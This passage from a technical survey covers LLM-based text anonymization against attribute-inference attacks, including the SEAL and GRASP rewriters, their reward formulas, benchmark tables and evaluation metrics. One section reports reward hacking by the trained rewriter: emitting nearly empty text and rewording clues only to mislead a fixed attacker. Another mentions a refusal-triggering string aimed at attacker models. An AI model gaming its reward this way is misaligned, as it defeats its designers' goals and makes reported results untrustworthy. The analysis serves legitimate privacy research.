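L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(x_w | x) / π_ref(x_w | x)] − β log [π(x_l | x) / π_ref(x_l | x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a rewrite, and π_ref is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the better rewrite gains probability relative to the worse one.

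After training, the 8B model rewrites the text, tries to infer the author's attributes from the result, and uses its own criticism in the next round. Kim and colleagues tested it on comments by the 25 people they had held back, with GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 39.1% after one round and 26.3% after three. With the GPT-4o loop, its accuracy was 43.4%.

On 500 harder texts, which spread the clues through a narrative, accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 50.5%. GPT-4o's loop reached 56.8%.

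One test phrase, "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", suggests that its author is a software developer. Azure left it unchanged. SEAL rewrote it as "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which removes the clue to the author's occupation but also loses the joke.

### GRASP's reward

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh argue that DPO teaches a model only to copy GPT-4o's preferences among its own rewrites. In GRASP, they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates rewrites and learns from their scores. They started from Llama 3.1 8B after SEAL's first training stage. A frozen copy of that model, the *reference model*, serves as both attacker and judge.

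The *privacy reward* measures how little the attacker can infer:

r_p = 0.7 × (1 − n/N) + 0.3 × (1 − c)

N is the number of attributes to hide, n is the number the attacker guesses confidently, and c is its average confidence in those guesses. If the attacker makes no confident guesses, r_p is 1.

The *utility reward*, r_u, averages the judge's scores for readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented content. The total reward combines the two:

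R = 0.9 r_p + 0.1 r_u

R takes this value only if the rewrite's utility reward is at least 0.55 (the *utility floor*) and its word count is between half and twice the original's (the *length band*). Otherwise, R is −1.

The next table applies the formula to a comment whose author wants to hide a low income. The first three texts appear in the GRASP paper. The fourth text and all the scores are invented.

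| Rewrite | Attacker's confidence | r_p | r_u | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days" (unchanged) | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| "Housing costs eat up most of my income these days" | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live." | no guess | 1 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| "expensive" | no guess | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | −1.53 |

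The single word fails both conditions. Without them, its reward would have been 0.93, nearly as high as the third rewrite's, because utility has so little weight. With eight attributes to hide, stopping one more guess adds at least 0.08 to the reward, while a drop in utility from 1 to 0.55 subtracts only 0.045. The reward therefore provides little incentive to keep utility above the floor.

### Learning from a group of rewrites

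The last column of the table shows how the model learns from these scores. The method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each training text, the model writes eight versions, and each version's *advantage* is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the words of above-average rewrites more probable and those of below-average rewrites less probable. For each word, it maximises

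min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the word's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rewrite. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range, so the model gains nothing from a bigger change in one update. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, which helps it keep writing fluent English.

GRPO scores only finished rewrites, so GRASP doesn't need A4NT's Gumbel-softmax to pass gradients through the choice of words. GRPO is related to REINFORCE, but its estimates vary less because it compares each rewrite with others of the same text, which all score lower if the text is hard to anonymize.

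### Results on 723 and 500 texts

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh used SEAL's two test sets: 723 comments by the 25 held-back people, and the 500 harder texts. GLM-5, a much stronger model than the one that supplied the reward, served as both attacker and judge. The overall score is the proportion by which accuracy fell minus the proportion of utility lost. The table gives the round with the best overall score for both SEAL and GRASP, and also the most private round for GRASP.

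| Rewriter | 723 comments: accuracy | Utility | Overall | 500 hard texts: accuracy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | – | 78.1% | 1.00 | – |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.95 | −0.033 | 73.4% | 0.92 | −0.023 |
| Loop with Qwen3 | 45.4% | 0.94 | 0.207 | 51.7% | 0.93 | 0.265 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.88 | 0.284 | 46.5% | 0.90 | 0.301 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 0.292 | 45.4% | 0.88 | 0.299 |
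| SEAL | 26.2% | 0.79 | 0.368 | 42.0% | 0.80 | 0.266 |
| GRASP, best overall | 26.0% | 0.82 | 0.396 | 37.9% | 0.78 | 0.294 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 | 0.368 | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.281 |

On the 723 comments, GRASP has the best overall score, though its lead over SEAL is small. On the hard texts, the Gemini and Claude loops score slightly higher than GRASP. They keep more of the text but hide less about the author, and in the overall score a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. GRASP is therefore still the better choice for an author who mainly wants privacy.

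The opponents that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh call frontier models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, are their makers' smaller, cheaper models from 2025. A stronger model in the loop might well do better. The result against SEAL is firmer because GRASP also had the better overall score on both sets when Qwen3 and GPT-OSS were used for the attacks and judging.

GRASP hides some attributes much better than others, which the averages don't show. In its most private round on the 723 comments, accuracy fell from 47% to 5% for location and from 76% to 30% for age. It hardly changed for income (56% to 54%) and rose for place of birth (32% to 50%). On the hard texts, accuracy for place of birth fell from 91% to 12%, so the rise may be due to the smaller set of relevant comments. GRASP covers only the eight attributes in SynthPAI, so hiding political views would require retraining it on new data.

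The rent comment shows how the systems differ. After five rounds, the Claude loop produced "housing costs take up a significant portion of my expenses these days", which still suggests a tight budget. SEAL ended with "a significant amount of funds is being allocated to a particular area", which is too vague to mean much. GRASP's "It can be expensive to find a place to live" is natural English and hides the author's income, but it turns a complaint about her own rent into a general remark about housing.

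GRASP runs on a single graphics processor at about 1% of GPT-4o's price. A full round takes 13.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 for the commercial models.

### How the rewriter cheated

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted. GRASP is vulnerable to it because its reference attacker, unlike A4NT's classifier, is not updated in response to the rewriter's output. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh kept the attacker fixed and changed the reward instead.

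In one of the two tricks the paper describes, the model had no length limit and learned to produce nearly empty text, which reveals nothing about the author. The required length range now prevents this.

The other trick appeared when the reward penalised only correct guesses. The model kept the revealing clue but reworded it just enough to make the reference attacker guess wrong. In an invented example, it might change *my pension* to *my monthly payout*. A weak attacker could then guess that the author is a young employee, while a stronger one would still recognise a pensioner. GRASP's final reward penalises a confident wrong guess as much as a correct one, so the model no longer gains a higher reward by misleading the attacker.

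To test each part of the design, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh removed the parts one at a time. These are the results after three rounds.

| Version of GRASP | 723 comments: accuracy | Utility | 500 hard texts: accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 23.4% | 0.73 | 37.7% | 0.77 |
| No reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 0.91 | 56.4% | 0.92 |
| No confidence term | 64.3% | 0.99 | 77.3% | 1.00 |
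| Penalty for correct guesses only | 25.2% | 0.75 | 39.5% | 0.78 |
| No utility floor | 21.5% | 0.65 | 31.3% | 0.68 |
| No attacker feedback while rewriting | 23.9% | 0.69 | 35.6% | 0.72 |
| 2,000 training texts instead of 5,000 | 25.3% | 0.75 | 38.2% | 0.79 |
| Groups of four rewrites instead of eight | 33.3% | 0.87 | 50.6% | 0.89 |

The confidence term matters most. Without it, the first two rewrites of the rent comment would have the same privacy reward, because the attacker makes a guess in both cases. When all the rewrites in a group have the same privacy reward, only utility separates them, and utility is highest when the text is unchanged. The utility of 0.99 suggests that the model learned to leave the text alone.

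The evidence for the disguised clues is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that penalising only correct guesses raised the attacker's accuracy on the hard texts from 37.7% to 43.0%. But the 37.7% comes from the full system's third round, and the 43.0% from the other version's second round. After three rounds each, the gap is 1.8 points, and after two rounds the full system was slightly worse. On the 723 comments the gap is also 1.8 points, which is no more than the difference between the paper's two evaluations of the full system after three rounds (23.4% and 25.2%). The disguised clues may well be real, but these results don't show that they did much harm.

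Similarly, attacker feedback seems to help the model keep the text's meaning more than it helps hide attributes. Without feedback, the attacker's accuracy was about the same on the 723 comments and slightly lower on the hard texts, but utility fell on both.

### The losses of 2018 and the reward of 2026

A4NT's three losses and GRASP's reward deal with the same three problems: hiding the attribute, keeping the meaning and writing good English.

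| Problem | A4NT (2018) | GRASP (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the attribute | Style loss: low when the classifier assigns the text to the other group | Privacy reward: high when the attacker makes few guesses, with little confidence |
| Keeping the meaning | Semantic loss: low when a second decoder can recover the original words | Judge's scores for meaning and invented content, with a floor |
| Writing good English | Language loss: low when a model of the target group's writing finds the text probable | Judge's score for readability, and a penalty for straying from the reference model |
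| Balance | Three terms of about equal size at the start of training | 90% privacy, 10% utility, with limits on utility and length |
| Attacker during training | Keeps learning | Fixed |

The goal in the first row changes from imitation to neutralisation. The style loss rewarded A4NT when the attacker gave a confident wrong answer, while GRASP's reward is highest when the attacker has no answer. GRASP can therefore delete a clue without replacing it with something typical of another group.

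The two methods' semantic terms also permit different edits. A4NT's reconstruction loss discourages both free paraphrase and the removal of facts. GRASP's judge can accept replacing *rent* with *housing*, and it can accept a missing detail if the overall score stays above the floor. GRASP is therefore better suited to hiding clues in the content, but it relies on a small model's assessment of meaning, which A4NT's cruder reconstruction loss does not need.

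The third row determines whose English the rewriter defaults to. A4NT defaulted to the target group's English, while GRASP defaults to that of its own reference model, which learned to rewrite from GPT-4o.

### Improving the loop without retraining the rewriter

Other researchers have tried to get better edits from existing models. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) lists several variants of the approach, including one that replaces revealing phrases with more general ones that are still true. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) presents a program that searches for the best instructions to give the model for each type of text, since a medical record and an online comment need different edits.

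Duan and colleagues (December 2025) attribute the poor results of small models partly to false alarms. A small attacker often reports weak or imaginary clues, and the anonymizer then deletes harmless text to remove them. The researchers added an *arbitrator*, the same small model with a different task, which rates how well the text supports each guess. The anonymizer acts only on the guesses that pass, and the loop stops when none do. On 525 synthetic conversations, this raised the utility of Llama 3 8B's rewrites from 0.73 to 0.88, while the attacker's success rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. The extra step needs no training because a small model can check a claim more easily than it can come up with one.

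The same study found a much lower utility for SEAL, 0.46, than the 0.86 Kim and colleagues had reported after three rounds. The two studies used different texts and judges, and Duan and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, although SEAL had learned from sequences of at most three. They attribute the low utility to SEAL having learned from GPT-4o how to edit but not when to stop. In GRASP's tests, SEAL's utility fell from 0.88 after one round to 0.68 after five, which is consistent with this explanation.

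In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (February 2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues introduce TRACE, a method that gives the anonymizer more precise directions. Language models compute *attention* scores, which measure how much each word contributes to the next step of processing. TRACE uses these scores from Llama 2 7B to list the words that seem to matter most to a guess, then gives the anonymizer the list and the attacker's reasoning.

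When GPT-3.5 was the anonymizer, the ordinary loop lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on synthetic conversations from 71.2% to 39.1%, and TRACE lowered it to 28.4%. When GPT-4o was the anonymizer, the two methods performed about equally on these texts (25.7% and 26.7%), though TRACE still did better on SynthPAI. The word list probably helps most when the anonymizer isn't good at finding the clues itself.

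Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the author's words unchanged and adding a string of text that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. On the open models they tested, this alone brought the attacker's accuracy below 7%. But the string doesn't remove any markers, so a human reader, or a model unaffected by the string, can infer as much as before.

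## How much of the meaning survives?

GRASP turned a complaint about rent into a general remark about housing. Whether that kept the meaning depends on what counts as meaning, a problem Prabhumoye and colleagues faced when they tried to test their back-translation system. If "My girlfriend loved the desserts" becomes "My partner liked the desserts", the *literal meaning* (what the sentence states as fact) changes, because the partner's sex is no longer stated and the praise is weaker. But the *intent* (what the writer is trying to do) is still to recommend the desserts.

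*Usefulness for a task* is a separate question of whether someone who acts on the rewritten text gets the same outcome as with the original. Changing *salad* to *chicken* may do no harm in a complaint about a restaurant's service, but in an order it brings the customer the wrong dish. Prabhumoye and colleagues thought a real task would be the ideal test of a rewriter, but they found it too hard to set up and asked people to compare sentences instead.

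Staab and colleagues later ran a test of this kind with 1,000 medical exam questions, which typically describe a patient and offer five answers. GPT-4o answered 85.4% correctly from the original text, 81.4% after one round of adversarial anonymization and 77.6% after two. The second round also lowered the attacker's accuracy from 63.1% to 52.3%. Some of the wrong answers were probably unavoidable, since a patient's age and sex can be evidence for a diagnosis.

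Which parts of a text need to survive depends on the task. For interview transcripts, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model checks eight aspects separately, including themes, personal stories, feelings and reasoning. A rewrite that keeps opinions and drops daily routines might suit a study of attitudes but would be useless for a study of habits.

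### A limit on every rewriter

Even a perfect rewriter can't always hide an attribute and keep the meaning. The argument has two premises:

1. The meaning predicts the attribute. Someone who knew what the author meant, but had never seen the wording, could guess the attribute better than chance.
2. A reader can recover the meaning from the rewritten text.

It follows that an attacker can recover the meaning, ignore the wording, and guess the attribute at least as well as someone who knew only the meaning. In symbols, with a for the attribute, m for the meaning and x′ for the rewritten text:

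I(a; x′) ≥ I(a; m)

Here I(a; x′) is the number of bits the text reveals about the attribute. It can be zero only if the meaning also reveals nothing about the attribute.

Suppose 80% of the people who write to Congress to ask for gun control are Democrats. An attacker who guesses "Democrat" for every such letter will be right 80% of the time, however a rewriter words the request. Changing the request to "please act on this" would hide the author's party better, but the representative wouldn't know what the author wanted.

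The argument still allows rewriters to remove spelling, slang and any other evidence that the meaning doesn't carry. The limit also applies to the best possible attacker, and a classifier that uses only function words may do much worse. The second premise assumes that the attacker understands the text as well as its intended readers do, which is reasonable for a public post but less so for a letter between friends who share private jokes.

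How much a rewriter can hide depends on which kind of meaning it has to keep. *Girlfriend* is evidence of the writer's gender, and a rewriter that must keep the literal meaning has to leave that evidence in. If it only has to keep the text's recommendation, it can write *partner* instead.

Staab and colleagues reviewed 23 cases in which GPT-4 could still confidently infer a personal attribute from a Reddit profile after three rounds of anonymization. Ten concerned sex, seven relationship status, five education and one occupation. The texts were about things like giving birth, using dating apps or struggling with a college course load. Staab and colleagues doubted that even a person could anonymize them without losing much of their meaning.

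### Avoidable and unavoidable changes

A4NT's output contains both kinds of damage. These are some of the sentences whose meaning it changed.

| Task | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Adult to teen | "i'd tell my wife how much i love her" | *wife* → *crush* |
| Adult to teen | "i do believe all you need is love." | "i dont think all you need is love." |
| Obama to Trump | "but i'm going to need your help." | *need your help* → *fight for your country* |
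| Obama to Trump | "that's how our democracy works." | "that's how our horrible horrible trade deals." |

In the first sentence, having a wife is strong evidence that the author isn't a teenager, and Shetty and colleagues see no obvious way to hide the author's age without altering such words. A vaguer phrase such as *someone special* would avoid a false statement, but it would still omit the fact that the author is married.

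The second change was unnecessary. Teenagers and adults can both believe that love is all you need, so the opinion is weak evidence of age. The teenage marker is presumably the missing apostrophe in *dont*, and the rewriter reversed the sentence's meaning to use it. A better rewriter could have kept the opinion and changed only the style.

In the speeches, a request for help became a promise to fight, which changes the intent as well as the facts. The trade deals came from the topics Trump talks about, which A4NT's style loss can't separate from his style.

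### Is a political position a marker or part of the message?

Prabhumoye and colleagues treated a writer's political position as a marker that their system should change while keeping the intent. This makes sense when the position is incidental. Someone who writes "thank you for your vote on guns, you answered my letter so quickly" may mainly want to praise the quick reply, so a rewriter could drop the mention of the vote.

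But many people write to politicians to take a position. One commenter thanked a politician for standing up "for justice and against bigotry", and listed racism, homophobia and sexism. The Republican version began "thanks for standing up for the constitution and get rid of obamacare". It still thanks the politician, but for different political positions. Staff counting supporters of a health care law would put this commenter on the wrong side.

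Prabhumoye and colleagues also turned negative reviews into positive ones, and remarked that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to separate a sentence's sentiment from what it says. The same seems true of an opinion on health care, which supports the second answer.

Whether a rewrite can hide the author's political position and keep the meaning depends on the comment. If the position is incidental, a rewriter can leave it out and keep the intent, but if it is the point of the comment, the author has to choose between stating it and hiding it. Replacing the position with its opposite is bad in either case, because the author then appears to support something they oppose.

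### What human judges found

Shetty and colleagues compared A4NT with round-trip translation through German and French on 745 blog sentences. For each sentence, three crowd workers saw the original with its rewrites and picked the rewrite closest in meaning. A4NT ranked first for 59.46% of the sentences and translation for 43.76%.

These figures add up to more than 100% because both systems could rank first for the same sentence, and an output identical to the original ranked first automatically. Part of A4NT's lead therefore came from leaving sentences unchanged, as Shetty and colleagues acknowledge. That is the right choice when a sentence doesn't reveal the attribute being hidden. But the version of A4NT in this comparison didn't hide much, since it lowered the classifier's F1 only from 0.90 to 0.79 (translation lowered it to 0.85).

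The workers also could not report that both rewrites were bad. If one system changed *wife* to *crush* and the other changed it to *dog*, the first would win even though both rewrites changed the meaning.

Prabhumoye and colleagues did allow for ties. Eleven graduate students compared their system with the cross-aligned autoencoder.

| Task | Preferred back-translation | Preferred the autoencoder | No preference |
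|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | 39.55% | 14.55% | 45.90% |
| Gender | 43.41% | 15.23% | 41.36% |

Among the judgments of slant that expressed a preference, 73% favoured back-translation. But nearly half of all the answers were "no preference", which could mean either that both rewrites were good or that both were bad.

The wording of the questions hid other problems. For slant, the judges had to say which sentence kept "the same semantic intent" while changing the political position. A judge who thought that changing the position also changed the meaning had no way to report this. For gender, the judges had to consider sentiment and context and ignore changes of food. The system turned "my wife ordered country fried steak and eggs" into "my husband ordered the chicken salad and the fries". Both sentences are neutral reports of an order, so a judge could accept this rewrite even though it got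 the spouse and the meal wrong.

Staab and colleagues asked 50 participants for absolute ratings instead. They took 100 synthetic Reddit comments and anonymized each one twice, once with Azure and once with one to three rounds of the GPT-4 loop. Five people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same comment. Participants first judged whether the new text was readable and typical of online writing. Then they saw the original and judged whether the meaning had survived and whether the new text was a usable replacement. All scores run from 0 to 1.

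| Version | Readable | Meaning kept | Typical | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 loop, average | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 loop, round 1 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 loop, round 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 loop, round 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

People clearly preferred the language model's text to Azure's asterisks. But the text's meaning score fell with every round while readability rose slightly, perhaps because vague sentences are easy to read. The usability score of 0.93 is also a little high because Staab and colleagues took the median of the five ratings, which for a yes-or-no question is the majority vote. About 80% of the individual votes were "yes".

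The top mark for meaning allowed differences in expression and "minor non-relevant details". One comment described past winters as "freeze your face off brutal", and the loop changed this to a cold season that was "definitely noticeable". The person who wrote a comment should judge whether such a difference is minor, but these comments were written by a language model, so nobody could make that judgment.

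### How automatic scores and language-model judges err

Few researchers can pay people to read thousands of rewrites, so most published results rely on automatic scores. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried two such scores, word overlap and embedding similarity, and concluded that neither captured changes in meaning well.

Word-overlap metrics give credit for copied words, regardless of how the changed words affect the meaning. If all words are weighted equally and *believe* and *think* count as synonyms, the A4NT sentence that reversed its author's belief in love has a METEOR score of about 0.45. The sentence with the harmless change of *yeh* to *ooh* scores lower, at about 0.42.

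Overlap can also favour text that few people would want to post. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined overlap with a language model's ratings into a utility score. On Reddit profiles, Azure scored 0.833 and adversarial anonymization 0.789, because Azure's masking leaves most of the words in place. Ten people who rated samples from both methods preferred adversarial anonymization. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave it 6.74 for keeping the meaning and intent, against 4.22 for Azure, and 6.82 for social acceptability, against 2.27.

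Averaging causes a different problem. Duan and colleagues average a language model's marks for readability, meaning and the absence of invented facts. The first two marks run from 1 to 10, and dividing by 10 puts them on the same scale as the third. A fluent, empty sentence that invents nothing therefore scores

(1 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.7

even with the lowest possible mark for meaning. GRASP averages the same three qualities, so a sentence like this could clear its utility floor of 0.55. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) replaces the third mark with a measure of word overlap. This makes it harder for an empty sentence to score well, but it also penalises a good paraphrase.

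Embedding similarity mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same thing, so a rewrite that stays on topic can score high even if it drops or reverses the author's point. When Staab and colleagues ran their loop with Llama 3.1 70B, the typical similarity between a comment and its rewrite was 0.93 after one round and 0.84 after three. Unrelated comments scored 0.23, but that baseline is easy to beat by staying on topic.

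A language-model judge can at least follow an argument, but it tends to give higher scores than people do. GPT-4 scored readability 0.19 higher than people did for Azure's texts and 0.11 higher for the loop's texts, so it understated the gap between them. Its meaning scores for individual texts from the loop typically differed from the human scores by 0.13. The average human score for meaning fell by only 0.12 between the first and third rounds, so GPT-4's score for a single text is too rough to show whether another round went too far. Averages over many texts are more reliable, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

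### Editing only what the intent doesn't need

Shen and colleagues think anonymizers lose too much meaning because they treat every attribute alike. Their system, IntentAnony, first works out what the writer is trying to do and then removes only the personal details that this purpose doesn't require. It has four steps:

1. A language model identifies the writer's intents from a list of five: self-expression, social interaction, showing professional skills, sharing information and disclosing something sensitive.
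2. For each attribute, the model collects the phrases that support a guess and explains what each one contributes. Shen and colleagues call this an *evidence chain*.
3. The system sets an *exposure budget* for each attribute, on a five-level scale from hardly any editing to complete removal. The budget depends on the setting and the intents.
4. The model rewrites the text. It removes the evidence that the intents don't need and keeps or generalises the rest.

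Someone might write, "I'm a nurse in Leeds and my husband thinks I should switch to nights. Is it worth the extra pay?" The writer wants career advice, so *nurse* has to stay, but an anonymizer could remove the city and change *my husband* to *my family*. One that hides every attribute might produce "Is it worth changing my working hours?", which would get less useful answers.

The main test used DeepSeek-V3.2 as rewriter, attacker and judge.

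| Method | Reddit profiles: attacker's accuracy | Utility | SynthPAI: attacker's accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 1.00 | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 36.5% | 0.79 | 33.4% | 0.72 |
| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.92 | 41.0% | 0.92 |

On the Reddit profiles, IntentAnony hid about as much as adversarial anonymization and kept more of the text. On SynthPAI it also kept more, but the attacker's accuracy was 7.6 points higher. The ten human raters gave IntentAnony 7.53 for meaning and intent, compared with 6.74 for adversarial anonymization. Their scores for how private the text seemed were almost the same (7.48 and 7.50). IntentAnony needs only one rewriting pass, and adversarial anonymization used 2.8 times as many tokens.

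The test favours a system built around intent, because Shen and colleagues removed texts whose intent was unclear or only weakly expressed. Many ordinary posts are probably like that. Recognising intent is also difficult. On texts that people had labelled, the intents DeepSeek-V3.2 listed overlapped with the human labels by about 70% on average (intents on both lists as a share of those on either). Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the comparison, reached 78%.

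More importantly, the model infers the writer's intent without asking the writer. IntentAnony's instructions give political views as an example of a sensitive disclosure, so it may classify a comment as meant to express the author's politics and keep the evidence of them. This would suit someone who wants to take a public stand, but it would be a serious mistake for someone who wants to argue about a policy without revealing which party they support. Asking the writer which details matter would be a simple improvement.

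### The loss of personal voice

A rewrite can keep a text's facts and intent but no longer sound like its author. Language models can cause this loss of voice even when nobody asks them to hide anything. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, and measured 13 features of style before and after. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Their rewrites had fewer contractions, fewer uses of *I* and *my*, longer words and a more varied vocabulary.

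Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32%. The instruction was better at stopping them from adding flourishes than at stopping them from removing contractions and pronouns. Embedding similarity stayed between 0.84 and 0.90, which van Nuenen takes as confirmation that the content survived. But the rewrites also used more abstract language and fewer words such as *because*. An author's explanation of why something happened is arguably part of the meaning, and losing it barely changes a similarity score.

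Someone who wants to hide an attribute wants to lose some of this style. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that rewriting academic abstracts with a language model weakened the traces of the authors' native languages. The effect was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after such models came into use. This effect is an upper bound on what happens in practice, because one model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors use these tools selectively or not at all.

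In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) tried to measure what people lose when their writing is altered in this way. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the past tweets of 250 users in formal prose, without slang, cultural references or personal details. Two other language models judged that the meaning was intact in 94.8% of cases.

Claude then paraphrased another tweet by each user twice, once using the original tweets as a guide and once using the neutral ones. The two judges compared each paraphrase with a human-written version and chose the one that better fitted the user. They chose Claude's version 49.7% of the time when it was guided by the original tweets and 13.0% of the time when it was guided by the neutral ones.

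The 49.7% is weaker evidence of good imitation than it looks, because the judges agreed on 53% of those cases, and two judges choosing at random with the same overall preferences would have agreed on 49%. The 13.0% is more convincing, because both judges chose the human version in 75.6% of cases. Arefin and Hammad also asked 15 graduate students, apparently about a single example, and 14 preferred the real reply to the one based on neutral text. The experiment tests whether a model can learn a voice from the neutral tweets, so it measures the loss of voice only indirectly.

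Authors may not notice the loss. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit a language model's drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until they sounded right. The researchers measured stylistic similarity with a model trained to compare writing styles. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but they remained closer to the language model's. Participants still rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as texts they had written alone. These ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.244, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

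Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overlook traces of the model's style, or the measure may pick up features people don't care about. If the second is right, the loss of voice matters less to authors than the measurements suggest.

An author can edit an anonymized text by hand to restore some of their voice, but this can also restore markers of their attributes. The successful edits in this study included unusual punctuation, possible typos, British spellings and explicitly religious phrases, all of which an attacker could use.

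## Do rewritten texts fool attackers the system was not trained against?

Authors can't choose who will try to profile them, so a rewriter has to work against attackers that played no part in its training, called *held-out attackers*. Shetty and colleagues tested A4NT's age rewrites against ten held-out neural networks that differed in size and design (LSTMs, convolutional networks and combinations of the two). The table gives F1 scores on whole documents, where random guessing scores 0.54.

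| Version of the text | Classifier with the design used in training | Ten held-out classifiers: mean | Ten held-out classifiers: best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A4NT, embedding loss | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| A4NT, reconstruction loss | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| A4NT, reconstruction and language losses | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The version in the last row, which human judges rated best for meaning, cut the ten classifiers' mean score from 0.85 to 0.53, about the level of chance. A good part of A4NT's effect therefore carries over to classifiers it was not trained against. But the best of the ten still scored 0.62, which matters more to an author than the mean.

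Shetty and colleagues trained all ten attackers on ordinary blog posts, with no texts rewritten by A4NT. An attacker with access to A4NT could look for any traces it leaves in the text.

### A new attacker for a finished system

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on a related problem. They wanted programs that make decisions from text, such as whom to hire, to ignore the writer's race, gender and age. An encoder h turns a tweet x into a list of numbers, h(x). A classifier c uses the numbers for a harmless task, such as predicting whether the tweet's emoji were positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the author's attribute z from the same numbers. Training minimises two losses:

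L_adversary = L(adv(h(x)), z)

L_encoder = L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

Here y is the correct answer to the harmless task, L is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the attribute. The minus sign lowers the encoder's loss when the adversary does worse. A gradient reversal layer, as in Emmery and colleagues' Bible experiment, allows training on both losses in one pass, with λ scaling the reversed gradient.

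The race labels came from a collection of tweets whose creators had estimated each author's group from location and vocabulary. Elazar and Goldberg kept only the high-confidence estimates and used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors, so the labels record dialect rather than race. For gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), they used tweets by 436 people whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

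During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to within four points of 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output vectors. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same tweets.

| Attribute and harmless task | New attacker, encoder trained without an adversary | New attacker, encoder trained with an adversary |
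|---|---|---|
| Race, predicting emoji | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, predicting whether the tweet mentions another user | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, predicting mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, predicting mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed between a sixth and three-fifths of the attacker's advantage over chance. The remaining advantage was measured on single tweets, and an attacker with several tweets by the same author could do better. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 tweets would raise accuracy from 63.1% to about 89%.

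Elazar and Goldberg traced most of the leak to the LSTM that combines the words in a tweet. Rare words explain some of the rest. Tweets that at least nine out of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A word like *Bestfrand* may be strongly tied to one group but appear too rarely for training to adjust its word vector. They ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder cleans only the tweets it trained on, because attackers still scored 8 to 14 points above chance on the training tweets themselves.

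Timing probably matters too. During training, the encoder only has to fool the current version of the adversary, which must keep adjusting as the encoder changes. An attacker trained afterward works against a fixed encoder and has no time limit.

Some remedies helped, but none removed the attribute completely, and combining them was no better. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% for race, and to 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten adversaries, the encoder no longer learned its main task. A larger adversary lowered accuracy for gender to 55.4% but didn't help with race, and one of the larger sizes raised accuracy for age to 60.2%. Raising λ often helped, until training became unstable. Resetting the adversary at intervals or giving it extra layers didn't help further.

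This experiment shows that a training adversary's failure to beat chance is poor evidence that an attribute is gone, so researchers should train a new attacker before they claim success. It doesn't prove that A4NT or a rewriter based on gradient reversal leaks, because it attacked an encoder's internal numbers, and real attackers see only text. If a decoder writes from those numbers alone, its text can't reveal more about the author than the numbers do, and it may reveal less.

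### How well does the author know the attacker?

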